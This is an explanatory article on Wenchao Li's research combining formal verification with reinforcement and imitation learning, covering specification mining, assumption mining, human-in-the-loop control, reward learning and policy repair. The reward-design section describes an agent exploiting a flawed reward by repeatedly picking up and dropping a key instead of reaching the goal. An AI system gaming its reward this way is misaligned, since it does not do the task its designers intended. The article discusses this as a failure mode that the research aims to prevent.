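# Wenchao Li on safe reinforcement learning and the verification of neural controllers

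## Who is Wenchao Li, and why combine proof with learning?

Wenchao Li is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Boston University, where he directs the Dependable Computing Laboratory. His research combines machine learning with formal methods. In machine learning, a program learns a skill from data or practice. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. The hope is to guarantee that a learned controller for a car or a robot will never do certain things.

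Li worked on circuits before he turned to machine learning. He completed his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 under Sanjit Seshia. His dissertation was on specification mining, which means inferring the rules a system follows from records of its behaviour. It won an award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in electronic design automation, the field that builds software for designing and checking chips. The early papers in Li's curriculum vitae of February 2024 cover topics such as transient hardware faults and the reverse engineering of chips. He spent two and a half years at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, and joined Boston University in July 2016. By 2018 he and his student Weichao Zhou were publishing on how to learn safely from demonstrations.

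Li has done almost all of this work with collaborators. Li's students are often the first authors, and the tools for verifying neural controllers, including POLAR-Express, came out of a long partnership with Qi Zhu's group at Northwestern University. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave Li a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty, worth $598,980 over five years.

### A neural network at the wheel

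Suppose a neural network steers a car. Many times a second it receives the car's state (position, speed, heading, distance to other vehicles) and returns an action, such as a steering angle. Researchers call this rule for choosing actions from states a policy, or a controller. The network's rule consists of thousands of numbers that nobody chose by hand, so an engineer learns very little by reading them.

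Training the policy requires a description of the world it acts in, usually a Markov decision process. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) write this as (S, A, P, r, γ, d₀) in *One Subgoal at a Time*, a paper from Li's laboratory. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state, and r gives a numerical reward for each state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and d₀ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

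Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. This is a problem for safety because, in an average, frequent small gains can outweigh a rare crash. Suppose the reward subtracts 1,000 points for a collision, and more aggressive driving earns 20 extra points per trip but crashes once in a hundred trips. The crashes subtract 10 points per trip on average, so the aggressive policy comes out 10 points ahead and training will favour it. A bigger penalty raises the amount of extra reward needed to offset a crash, but enough extra reward can still offset it.

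Picking such numbers well is hard, so inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer them from recordings of a good driver. It looks for a reward function under which those drives would be sensible choices. It is a form of imitation learning, which covers any method of learning a task from demonstrations.

A specification states the requirement outright. To write one about behaviour over time, researchers use temporal logic, and the version that recurs in Li's papers is linear temporal logic (LTL). It starts from basic statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "collision" or "at the destination", and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time:

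- G p: p holds from now on, always. "G not collision" forbids every crash.
- F p: p holds at some point. "F destination" requires the car to arrive eventually.
- p U q: p holds at every step until q first does. "(not junction) U green" keeps the car out of the junction until the light turns green, and also requires that the light does turn green at some point.

A car that enters the junction on red has broken the last rule for the whole trip, however well it drives afterwards. With a reward, by contrast, later progress could offset the violation.

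Guo and colleagues assume a known labelling function, which specifies which basic statements, such as "green", are true in each state. That assumption is reasonable in their setting. But on a real road, a camera and probably a second neural network would have to supply the labels, and a proof about "junction" and "green" would be only as reliable as those labels.

Testing a car checks only a sample of its possible behaviours, so it can miss rare failures. If a policy crashes on one trip in 100,000, an engineer who runs 10,000 independent simulated trips has about a 90% chance of seeing no crash. A proof can cover all of the infinitely many trips that begin within a set of conditions, such as any speed between 10 and 15 metres per second and any position within half a metre of the lane's centre. But it covers only trips in a model. If the model's equations describe dry tarmac, the proof does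 not apply on ice, and if the specification leaves out cyclists, the car can satisfy it and still hit one.

### Li's stated view

Li has made the case for guarantees most directly in *Wenchao Li*, a profile Boston University published in March 2022, while he was still an assistant professor. He says that worries about safety and security are holding back the adoption of AI. In his view, large deployments of deep learning depend on trust, which depends on being able "to assess and demonstrate the safety of such systems". He adds, "There's still a lack of guarantees on the reliability of these systems."

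A staff writer wrote the rest of the profile, including the examples of drones and nuclear power plants as places where neural controllers might be used, and the question of how anyone can trust a machine they do not fully understand. Li's point is narrower and probably easier to defend, because a proof about a network's behaviour does not require anyone to understand how the network produces its outputs.

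The argument looks too strong as a claim about adoption in general. The profile opens with music recommendations and face recognition on phones, which spread without anyone proving much about them. The argument is more convincing for machines that can injure people, where a regulator, an insurer or a customer may want evidence that they can check for themselves. Most of Li's papers address such machines, and his public statements concern the reliability of learned systems of this kind rather than superintelligence or AI law. The titles of his talks ("The Rocky Road to Safe Autonomy", "(Im)proving Safety of Neural Network-Controlled Systems") suggest the same interests.

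### AdvIBP, the profile's example

The profile illustrates the approach with AdvIBP, a method by Li and his then student Jiameng Fan for training image classifiers rather than controllers. The method is meant to protect against adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the network misclassify them. A network is robust at a given image if no change of up to ε in each pixel alters its answer.

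Training for robustness means minimising the worst loss (the network's error score) over all permitted changes to the image, and in general that worst case is intractable to compute. Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, instead compute a lower and an upper bound on it. The lower bound comes from an attack algorithm that searches for a damaging change, since the true worst case must be at least as bad as whatever the attack finds. The upper bound comes from interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take and uses simple arithmetic to calculate the resulting ranges layer by layer through the network. This upper bound can be far too pessimistic, because the arithmetic treats linked quantities as independent. For x between 0 and 1, for example, it would put x − x, which is always 0, somewhere between −1 and 1.

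AdvIBP reduces both losses together. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights. When the two gradients broadly agree, the method steps in a direction between them. When they conflict, it follows one of them, minus the part that would make the other loss worse. Fan and Li compute the balance between the gradients from running averages of earlier ones, because computing it from the current batch of data would bias the step.

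In tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each pixel's value could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest AdvIBP network misread 1.58% of the clean test images and 3.17% under a strong attack, and the interval bounds failed to certify 8.23%. The true worst-case error on that test set is therefore between 3.17% and 8.23%. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is much harder. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the best network left 66.57% of the test images uncertified, so the guarantee covered about a third of them.

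According to the profile, AdvIBP matches or outperforms the state of the art, which is a little generous. Its main rival, CROWN-IBP, left 66.94% uncertified in that CIFAR-10 test, so AdvIBP did slightly better. On MNIST at 0.3, CROWN-IBP did better, with 6.68% uncertified. The 6.60% in Fan and Li's abstract comes from a hybrid of the two methods.

For a car, the larger gap is that this sort of certificate covers only one image and one answer. A steering network's output changes what the cameras capture next, and errors too small to matter in one frame can add up over ten seconds of driving.

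### What the expert should supply

The CAREER project, "Specification-Guided Imitation Learning", starts from a different weakness, the data. In Stanton's *BU ENG Researcher Wenchao Li Receives Prestigious NSF CAREER Award*, Li says human demonstrations can be "inadequate, partial, imperfect, environment-specific, or suboptimal in practice". He wants the expert to provide both a specification of what the task entails and demonstrations of how to do it.

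Li's best argument is that recordings of good driving contain hardly any examples of what to avoid, because good drivers do not crash. An engineer could produce some, but Li asks his readers to imagine wrecking an expensive vehicle hundreds of times to get them. Writing down "never collide" is cheaper and covers every crash. In *Professor Wenchao Li Earns NSF CAREER Award*, Kleber writes that a system trained only on safe and successful driving lacks the context to recognise an unsafe situation. Li says in the same article that he hopes for systems "better aligned with users' intents", which here means machines that do the task their users had in mind.

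The grant's abstract, on Boston University's *CAREER* page, shares some wording with Li's quotations, so the two are not really independent, but it contains one more technical argument. Rewards in a Markov decision process depend only on the current state and action. If a taxi must collect a passenger at the station and then drive to the airport, but the state records only the taxi's position, the reward cannot distinguish arriving with the passenger from arriving empty. An automaton, a small machine with stages such as "no passenger yet" and "passenger aboard", tracks progress through the task, and the reward can then depend on the stage. One could also add the missing fact to the state by hand, but for a long task someone has to work out which facts are needed, and a temporal-logic formula already contains them.

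The argument is limited because, although "never collide" is easy to write, "merge politely" is much easier to show than to define. An expert can also forget to write down a rule as easily as fail to demonstrate it. The project does not propose to drop demonstrations, and these are good reasons to keep them.

### Symbols whose names do not matter

Boston University's current biography of Li lists neuro-symbolic reasoning as one focus of his research. The term covers attempts to combine neural networks with the explicit handling of symbols, as in logic. One recent problem is that an ordinary network may treat "avoid a until b" and "avoid c until d" differently, although they are the same requirement with different names. This is because the network learns a separate list of numbers, an embedding, for every symbol. It also has no embedding for a symbol that was absent from its training.

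İlker Işık worked on this at Middle East Technical University in Ankara before becoming Li's doctoral student in 2025. In that earlier work, *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, which is not Li's, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024) gave all interchangeable symbols a shared learned embedding plus a random part to tell them apart. The network could then accept new symbols, but its answer to the same question could change with the random draw.

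*Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026), partly funded by the CAREER grant, removes the randomness. The network makes one copy of the input for each symbol. In each copy, it marks that symbol as "this one" and all the others as "some other one", and it processes every copy with the same weights. It shares information between copies by averaging, while each symbol keeps the result from its own copy. Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, which does not change the average. Işık and Li use this to prove that, for any renaming f, the network's answer to f(x) is f applied to its answer to x.

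Işık and Li tested this on logic puzzles, using training data in which the symbols always first appeared in the same order. An ordinary network trained on this data solved 41.57% of the propositional-logic problems, down from 95.62% with normal data. The new design solved 98.03%. The theorem guarantees only that the network's answers stay consistent when symbols are renamed, so it gets the remaining 2% wrong under every renaming. The computation required also grows with the number of symbols. They tested up to ten, whereas a real program can have hundreds of variables. Their network also cannot yet invent new variable names, which writing code or constructing a proof would often require.

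## How can a specification be learned?

A proof about a controller needs a specification, and engineers often lack a good one. In his doctoral dissertation, *Specification Mining*, Li (2013) cites a report from IBM Haifa that engineers got about 30% of their formulas wrong when they first ran formal verification on a new hardware design. Even a simple rule is easy to get wrong. Li gives the example of a lift whose door should stay closed until the lift reaches the target floor, written as G (moves → (door closed U at target floor)). The U ("until") operator also requires the lift to reach the target floor every time it moves, which an engineer who cared only about the door may not have intended.

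Li proposed mining specifications from execution traces. In a circuit, a trace is a recording of the signals at each clock tick.

### Rules from recordings

The simplest method starts from a template, which is a rule with blanks, such as G (a → X b). X means "at the next step", so the template means "whenever a happens, b happens at the next step". Li's example is a recording, or trace, of five steps: reset, request, reset, request, grant. A program fills the blanks with each of the six ordered pairs of different events and discards the rules that the trace contradicts. "A grant comes right after every request" fails, because a reset follows the first request. "A request comes right after every reset" is kept, because it holds for both resets. Two rules about what comes right after a grant are also kept, but only because the trace ends with the grant.

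The rule about resets is probably an accident. Requests come from outside the circuit, and a reset does not cause them. Perhaps the test program just happened to send a request after each reset, and one more reset followed by an idle step would refute the rule. An engineer would want the rule that every request eventually leads to a grant, which passes under a looser template, G (a → F b). But "every reset eventually leads to a grant" also passes, and Li notes that this template holds for almost any pair of signals.

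Longer recordings remove some accidental patterns, but the program will mine a circuit's bug as a rule if it shows up in every recording. The University of Washington's *Specification Mining*, a page about an earlier project on software, states its working assumption as "Common behavior is correct behavior" and says an expert examines the results. Li also wants an engineer to validate mined rules before anyone verifies a design against them. He designed a game, CrowdMine, that turns traces into pictures so that people who know nothing about circuits can look for patterns.

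With Alessandro Forin of Microsoft Research and Sanjit Seshia, Li developed a version for large chips, published in 2010 as *Scalable Specification Mining for Verification and Diagnosis*. Their tool, SAM, keeps only the moments when a signal changes. It has three main templates: changes in *a* and *b* alternate, *a* keeps its new value until *b* changes, or a change in *a* eventually leads to a change in *b*. From a trace of 5 million cycles of a processor with more than 20,000 signals, SAM mined 2,079 rules and merged them into 1,028. This took 51 seconds on a netbook.

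Engineers can use a thousand rules to find faults without reading every rule. SAM mines rules from one trace of a run that worked and one of a run that failed, then looks for rules that hold in one trace and break in the other. The earliest break suggests where and when the fault occurred. The rules don't have to be real requirements, since they serve only to compare the two runs. Li tested this by injecting 31 faults into a chip router. SAM identified the right module for all eight faults that were stuck signals or faulty state transitions, but for only 13 of the 23 that were wrong assignments or momentary errors.

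Templates find only the kinds of rule that somebody thought of in advance. Li and Seshia's *Sparse Coding for Specification Mining and Error Localization* (2012) doesn't use them. The method cuts a trace into short windows, each a grid of zeros and ones with a row for every signal and a column for every cycle. It then looks for a set of basic patterns that can reproduce any window by overlaying a few of them. In matrix form this is D = B ∘ S, where the columns of D are the windows, the columns of B are the patterns, and S records which patterns each window uses. A limit C on the number of patterns per window makes the code "sparse". The method also favours patterns that many windows share, because otherwise it could make every window its own pattern.

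The program locates an error by going through a failing trace and reporting the first window it cannot build from the patterns. Li tried this on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two competing requests to grant. He flipped one bit in each of 100 traces, and the program found the right three-cycle window in 84 of them.

A theorem also shows that the correct design could never produce a window that the program reports. The theorem requires windows of two cycles and good traces that include every starting state and every transition of the design, which is hard to achieve on a large chip. The program can still miss errors. For example, if the patterns "request 0, grant 0" and "request 1, grant 1" fall in the same cycle, overlaying them grants both requests at once. The program would accept this, although the arbiter must never do it.

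### Finding a missing assumption

Engineers can also use synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller directly from temporal-logic formulas. The specification requires the controller to meet certain guarantees in every environment that satisfies certain assumptions. If the engineer leaves out an assumption, there may be no controller that can do this.

One of Li's small examples amounts to a car that may move only when a junction is clear, but must move again and again for ever. No controller can guarantee this, because the environment can keep the junction blocked. A synthesis tool can compute the environment's winning plan, called a counterstrategy. *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis*, which Li published in 2011 with Lili Dworkin and Seshia, presents an algorithm that learns from the counterstrategy. The algorithm fills in templates until it finds an assumption that the counterstrategy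 always violates, such as G F clear ("the junction is clear again and again"). Adding this assumption rules out the counterstrategy. The algorithm then tries synthesis again, and repeats until a controller exists or it runs out of templates.

The method works with a restricted class of formulas, called GR(1), to save time. For temporal logic in general, deciding whether a controller exists can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

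Li tested the algorithm by deleting assumptions from specifications that had worked. In a driving task on a grid, the algorithm recovered the assumption that the destination does not stay blocked for ever in one round. It did less well on a communication bus designed by ARM, where the deleted assumption was that a component locks the bus only while requesting it. The algorithm proposed instead that the component must not hold the lock for ever, which was enough for synthesis to succeed. In the extreme case, the assumption "false" makes any specification achievable, because no environment can satisfy it. Li calls the method a recommendation system, which seems right, because someone still has to decide whether an assumption is true of the world.

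### When to call the driver

Writing down that the junction will clear does not clear it. In 2014 Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, proposed watching the assumptions while the car drives and calling the human when one fails. They had in mind what the US road safety regulator then called Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under some conditions but the driver must be available to take over. Their design has an automatic controller, a human, and an advisory controller that tells the human when to take charge. They set four criteria:

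- Monitoring: the decision to call the human depends on what has happened so far, including the environment's latest move, and never on predictions.
- Minimally intervening: the calls minimise a cost that combines the probability that the environment will force a failure with the cost of having the human drive.
- Prescient: the call comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the human's response time.
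- Conditionally correct: the automatic controller stays out of unsafe states until the call, and for T − 1 steps after it.

In their driving example, the road has two lanes of numbered squares, with odd numbers in one lane and even numbers in the other. Car A, on square 4, must keep car B, on square 6, in view without hitting anyone. Its sensors reach two squares ahead, or less if a car is in the way. Car C starts behind them on square 1. A and C can move up to two squares per step, and B only one. If C reaches square 5 and B reaches square 8 while A is on 4 or 6, C can hide B from A at the next step, so no fully automatic controller can guarantee that A will succeed.

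The algorithm treats the counterstrategy as a graph and removes the states fewer than T steps from failure. It then solves a standard minimum cut problem to find the set of transitions with the lowest total weight that separates the starting states from failure. The advisory controller watches for these transitions. They all take the form "if a now, then b next", because a car can observe such a transition when it happens. It can never observe that "the junction is clear again and again" has failed, since the junction might still clear later.

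With T set to one step, Li reports that three combinations of opening moves trigger a call to the driver: B stays put while C moves to 3, B stays put while C moves to 5, or B moves to 8 while C moves to 5. The example's rules allow nine combinations, so the controller calls the driver in a third of them. That is a lot for a controller that is supposed to intervene minimally, although "minimal" here only means having the lowest value of the chosen cost function.

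Li proves that the algorithm returns either a fully automatic controller or one that meets all four criteria, as long as failure is initially at least T steps away. If failure is closer than that, the human must drive from the start. The guarantee ends soon after the controller calls the driver. The proof assumes that the driver takes over in time, and it places no limits on what the driver does next. An engineer could choose a larger T to allow for distracted drivers, but the calls would come earlier and probably more often.

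### Rewards with blanks

A reward is a looser specification than a formula. In Li's later work with his student Weichao Zhou, a human chooses the structure of the reward and an algorithm learns the numbers from demonstrations. Their 2018 paper, which combined demonstrations with verification, restricted rewards to weighted sums of hand-chosen features. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) allows any reward that an engineer can write as a short program. The engineer writes a sketch of the program and leaves some of the numbers as "holes".

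Their example is Door-Key, a grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. By default, the agent earns a reward only at the goal, so an untrained agent gets very little guidance. The sketch lists the relevant events and has five holes, including the rewards for reaching the goal, unlocking the door and picking up the key, and the penalty for dropping it. The program can also use the episode's history, so that dropping the key brings no penalty once the door is unlocked.

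A good sketch can still fail if its holes are filled with the wrong numbers. If the agent earns 2 points for picking up the key and loses 1 for dropping it, it gains a point each time it does both, and may repeat this forever instead of going to the goal. The engineer can therefore add constraints on the holes. One in the paper requires that no other number exceed the reward for the goal, and another penalises dropping an unused key. The first would not be enough alone, because picking up and dropping the key a hundred times would earn more than a goal worth 50 points.

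The demonstrations do not contain the missing numbers, so the method has to infer them. Zhou and Li assume that the expert's behaviour is optimal for some choice of these numbers. Their algorithm proposes sets of numbers that satisfy the constraints and estimates how an optimal agent would behave under each. A neural network called a discriminator is trained to distinguish that behaviour from the expert's, and the algorithm shifts its proposals towards numbers that make the discriminator fail. It searches by sampling because the program's if-statements give it no gradient to follow. To save effort, it reuses the current agent's attempts, weighted to approximate those of an optimal agent.

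*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) applies the same division of labour to automata. A reward machine is the kind of automaton described in the CAREER proposal, with a reward on each transition. In the symbolic version, the human writes the stages and the conditions for moving between them, but leaves the rewards as symbols. In the proposal's taxi example, the human would write that picking up the passenger moves the task to its next stage, without saying how many points this earns. Bayesian inference then finds the most probable values given a few demonstrations. The aim is a machine that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from other behaviour.

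Both papers report better training on complex tasks, and rewards that still work when the layout changes. In the 2021 paper, the learned programs also significantly outperformed rewards from existing reward-learning algorithms. Some of that advantage probably comes from the sketch, which contains knowledge of the task that methods using only demonstrations lack. The constraints guarantee only that the numbers satisfy the stated relations, and Zhou and Li say that a program can satisfy every constraint and still be an ineffective reward.

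### Explaining the data but missing the task

Without a sketch, inverse reinforcement learning must infer the reward from demonstrations alone. Suppose every recording shows a warehouse robot driving to its charger, which stands beside a blue wall. The rewards "go to the charger" and "go to the blue wall" both fit the recordings perfectly. More recordings from the same building would not distinguish them, and a robot that learned the second reward would fail in a building where the charger is elsewhere.

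Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for task alignment instead of the usual aim, which they call data alignment. They define a task by a set of policies, an ordering of them from worse to better, and an acceptable subset. A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. The expert does not have to be optimal under such a reward.

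Their method, PAGAR, keeps a whole set R of candidate rewards, namely those under which no policy beats the expert by more than a chosen margin. If U_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward r, the regret of π is how far it falls short of the best policy:

Regret(π, r) = max over π′ of U_r(π′) − U_r(π)

PAGAR looks for the policy whose largest regret over all the rewards in R is as small as possible. Suppose the best possible score is 10 under both of the robot's rewards. Driving only to the charger scores 10 under the first and 2 under the second, driving only to the wall scores 2 and 10, and visiting both scores 8 and 8. The largest regrets are 8, 8 and 2, so PAGAR chooses the policy that visits both, and the robot wastes some time at the wall but gets charged.

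In practice, the algorithm trains two policies and the reward in turn. The "antagonist" policy learns to score well under the current reward. The "protagonist" policy, which the user keeps, learns from the same reward and partly from the antagonist's attempts. The algorithm then changes the reward to widen the gap between the two policies' scores, with a penalty for leaving R.

The basic theorem applies when R contains at least one task-aligned reward and there are n acceptable policies. The acceptable policies are exactly the top n under an aligned reward. A policy that ranks in the top n under every reward in R must therefore be acceptable, even if nobody knows which reward is aligned.

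The theorem about minimising regret also requires that the aligned rewards agree closely with the task's ordering among high-scoring policies, and that some policy close to the demonstrations has low regret even under the misaligned rewards. In the robot example, the second condition fails if the charger and the wall are too far apart for the robot to visit both. Zhou and Li think it reasonable to assume that the expert's policy has low regret, and they expect the first condition to hold more easily in tasks that either succeed or fail. But a user who does not know the true task cannot check either condition. Zhou and Li suggest adjusting the size of R according to how well the learned policy performs. The theorems therefore explain why the method might work, but they do not certify any particular trained policy.

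In experiments on Door-Key and a maze with obstacles, PAGAR learned good policies from ten demonstrations, and even from one, in fewer attempts than the methods it builds on, including GAIL, which trains a policy against a discriminator. Zhou and Li also took ten demonstrations from one maze and trained agents in three different ones, where PAGAR again outperformed the competing methods. This is the most relevant test because a reward that fits only the original maze should fail in the others.

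The gains were smaller on simulated walking and running robots that learned from fixed recordings. Adding PAGAR to an existing method, RECOIL, raised the average score over four runs from 106.87 to 111.16 on one robot and from 113.34 to 121 on another, and left a third robot's score at 108.40. The largest gain, from 80.84 to 92.94, was on a robot where RECOIL's own results varied by 17.62 either way, so four runs are too few to show how much PAGAR helps on average. PAGAR also made the results on that robot much more consistent, reducing the variation to 0.10.

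Zhou and Li first posted PAGAR in June 2023 and planned to apply it to other task-alignment problems. DBLP's list of Li's publications up to December 2025, *Wenchao Li 0001*, has no later title on the subject. Li's group has continued to work with written rules. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, for example, the user states the task as a temporal-logic formula, so no one has to infer it from demonstrations.

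## How can training make a policy safer?

An engineer with a correct specification can still train a policy that violates it, because ordinary training doesn't check the policy against the specification. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) illustrates this problem on a grid of 64 cells. A robot starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one while avoiding a few unsafe cells. At each step it has a 20% chance of moving at random, so even a cautious policy can lead it into an unsafe cell. The expert's own policy enters one within 64 steps with probability 24.6%.

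Zhou and Li gave an imitation algorithm 10,000 recordings of this expert, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. The expert fails 24.6% of the time, so the recordings must have been selected from its successful runs. The algorithm learned from them that the goal was valuable, but it treated the unsafe cells like their neighbours. The resulting policy entered an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%.

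### Learning from counterexamples

The algorithm was apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng developed. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = ω · f(s), where f(s) is a list of known features of state s, such as how close the robot is to certain landmark cells, and ω is the list of unknown weights. For any policy, μ is the list of discounted totals that the policy collects on average, one for each feature. The policy's expected total reward is ω · μ, so a policy whose totals are close to the expert's earns about as much as the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats.

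Zhou and Li extend this loop with a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a policy is to break a rule in a given Markov decision process. In the grid, the rule is that the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps must stay below a limit p*. If a policy breaks the rule, another program produces a counterexample, which is a set of trajectories into unsafe cells whose total probability exceeds p*. A single unsafe trajectory usually wouldn't show that the policy breaks the rule, because the rule allows some failures.

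The learner computes feature totals for the counterexamples too, and chooses the weights ω that maximise the smallest value of

ω · [k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π′ − μ_cex)]

Here μ_E belongs to the expert, π and π′ can be any of the safe policies found so far, and cex any of the counterexamples. The k term pulls the next policy towards the expert, and the 1 − k term pushes it away from the failures. With k = 1, this is plain apprenticeship learning.

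The algorithm starts at k = 1. When the checker rejects a policy, the algorithm lowers k towards the last value that gave a safe policy, or towards 0 if there is none yet. When a policy passes, the algorithm stores it and resets k to 1 to try to imitate the expert more closely. It stops when a safe policy is close enough to the expert, or when k can barely be lowered any further. In the second case, it returns the stored policy that is closest to the expert.

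With a limit of 20%, this method found a policy for the grid that enters an unsafe cell with probability 19.0% and is safer than the expert. With a limit of 5%, the probability was 4.2%.

According to the paper's theorem, if the algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule, it returns one that also satisfies the rule and is at least as close to the expert. The starting policy can be useless at the task. For the grid, Zhou and Li suggest a policy that keeps the robot in its first cell. If the search finds nothing better, the algorithm returns that policy, so the theorem guarantees safety but almost nothing about how well the robot does the task.

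Their cart-pole experiment shows that making a policy safer can worsen its performance. A cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The rule forbids the pole from leaning 20° or more while the cart is at least 0.3 units off centre on the same side. Plain imitation kept the pole up for 165 steps on average but broke the rule with probability 49.1%. The safest policy let the pole fall after 8 steps. When the probability of breaking the rule was limited to 10%, the new method lasted 136 steps and broke the rule with probability 7.2%. With a limit of 5%, it lasted 83 steps and broke the rule with probability 0.04%. A looser limit of 30% gave only 121 steps, evidently because the search finds an acceptable policy, which need not be the best one that the limit allows.

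The checker's answer for the robot is exact because the robot's grid is a finite model with known probabilities. For the cart, Zhou and Li had to build a finite model from sampled data. The 0.04% applies to that model, whereas they measured the 83 steps in the simulator. The theorem does not bound the difference between the model and the simulator, and a real cart would differ from both.

### Safety while the agent is still learning

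A finite model becomes impractical when the state contains many continuous quantities. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17, and allowing only ten values for each would give 10¹⁷ states. An agent that learns by trial and error can also do damage before there is a finished policy to check. Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, try to reduce accidents during training without a model of the environment.

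They give each action a safety score c(s, a), which is zero or negative, and more negative when the action is more dangerous. For the half-cheetah, c is minus the square of the body's rotation, because a robot that rotates a lot is likely to fall. The safety value G of an action is the expected total of these scores from then on:

G(s, a) = E[c(s, a) + G(s′, π(s′))]

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy takes there.

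Fan and Li treat G as a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles down. A swinging pendulum with friction, for example, keeps losing energy, so an engineer can prove, without calculating its path, that it will come to rest. Fan and Li reverse the sign, so G is zero at the safe resting states and negative elsewhere, and it should rise toward zero. They count exploration as safe if G does not fall from one step to the next.

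A neural network estimates G, and a Gaussian process estimates g, the change in G over one step. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns both a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and large far from them. By a known theorem, the true g is within βσ of the prediction with probability at least 1 − δ, for a suitable confidence factor β. The worst plausible change is therefore l = μ − βσ. In each state, the policy should choose the action that maximises

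Q(s, a) − M · max(0, −l) + exp(−l²)

Q is the expected total reward and M is a large positive number. The middle term penalises actions that might make G fall. The last term is largest when l is near zero, and Fan and Li include it to encourage actions that reduce the model's uncertainty.

They compared this with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions. In one task the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, and a "catastrophe" meant passing through the bottom position. The new method had no catastrophes during training and matched DDPG's final performance after about 40,000 steps, while DDPG needed 500,000. Some of this speed may have come from using the same function for the safety score and the reward, which gave the agent a second source of guidance towards the goal.

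On the half-cheetah, the new method needed about 50,000 steps to reach the level that DDPG reached after 700,000, and the robot fell less often. Both methods started with the same recording of a safe run. In a further test, Fan and Li tried two starting recordings, and the better one had earned 4,985 points, about what DDPG earned after 700,000 steps. So the agent may have had a nearly finished solution to copy, but DDPG had the recording too and learned from it much more slowly. When Fan and Li stopped updating the Gaussian process during training, the reward dropped and the robot fell more often, which is good evidence that the updates matter.

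Fan and Li promise "provable stability certificates" in the abstract, but their method does not deliver them. It turns the requirement that l be at least zero into a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. The theorem also requires a particular value of β, but they set β to 2 for the pendulum and estimated it from past measurements for the half-cheetah, so the stated probability is not guaranteed for either.

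The condition on G is a more basic problem. Fan and Li do not make the following argument, but it follows from their definition of G. Subtracting G(s, a) and c(s, a) from both sides gives

E[G(s′, π(s′))] − G(s, a) = −c(s, a) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the expected change in G. If G is exact and finite, this change is never negative, whatever the policy does. Suppose a robot walks off a ledge and scores −1 for the step over the edge, −100 for the landing and 0 afterwards because the run has ended. G goes from −101 to −100 to 0. It rises at each step, so the fall satisfies the condition. A dangerous policy has a more negative G than a safe one, but the condition depends only on whether G is rising.

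In practice G and g are estimates, so the penalty still affects training. It probably mostly discourages unfamiliar actions, where σ is large and l is therefore low. This may well prevent falls, but it does not certify that the trained policy is stable.

### Repairing a policy with a backup controller

Engineers can also leave a trained policy alone and pair it with a backup that takes over in dangerous situations. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration with Toyota and Carnegie Mellon University, starts from this arrangement. The backup uses a model of the system's motion to check whether each action the policy proposes can be followed by actions that keep the system safe for the next T steps. If not, the backup substitutes a safe action or, if none exists, can only warn of the violation.

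Frequent switching between the two controllers can make a car weave or slow down. The backup is also too slow for a real car. In the driving experiment, the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. The policy took 0.0003 seconds to choose one, but the backup took 0.39 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues therefore use the backup to train the policy. In "naive" repair, they run the policy and backup together, record what the pair does, and retrain the policy to copy it. They repeat this until the backup no longer intervenes in the recorded runs. This requires access to the network's weights, but not the policy's original training data or reward.

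They also prove a bound on how much performance the interventions can cost. Suppose that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, that a run lasts H steps, and that the original policy is optimal for this cost. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probabilities that the backup intervenes at least once, twice and three times in a run. The expected extra cost is then at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

They conclude that the extra cost can grow with the square of H, which is too pessimistic. A shorter argument, which is not in the paper, gives a tighter bound. Nothing in their setting is random after the starting state, so a run in which the backup never intervenes goes exactly as it would without a backup. Only a fraction ε₁ of runs can change, each by at most 1 per step, so the extra cost is at most ε₁H. With 100 steps and interventions in 10% of runs, the bound is 10, which can still be a serious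 loss. A policy that copies the pair imperfectly may do worse.

To limit the loss, "minimally deviating" repair looks for a safe policy whose actions are as close as possible to the original's. It starts with safe trajectories from a naive repair. An optimiser then adjusts their states and actions to bring the actions closer to what the original policy would have done, while keeping every state safe and consistent with the model of motion. The policy learns from the adjusted trajectories, then goes through naive repair again in case it has become unsafe. These steps repeat until the deviation stops shrinking.

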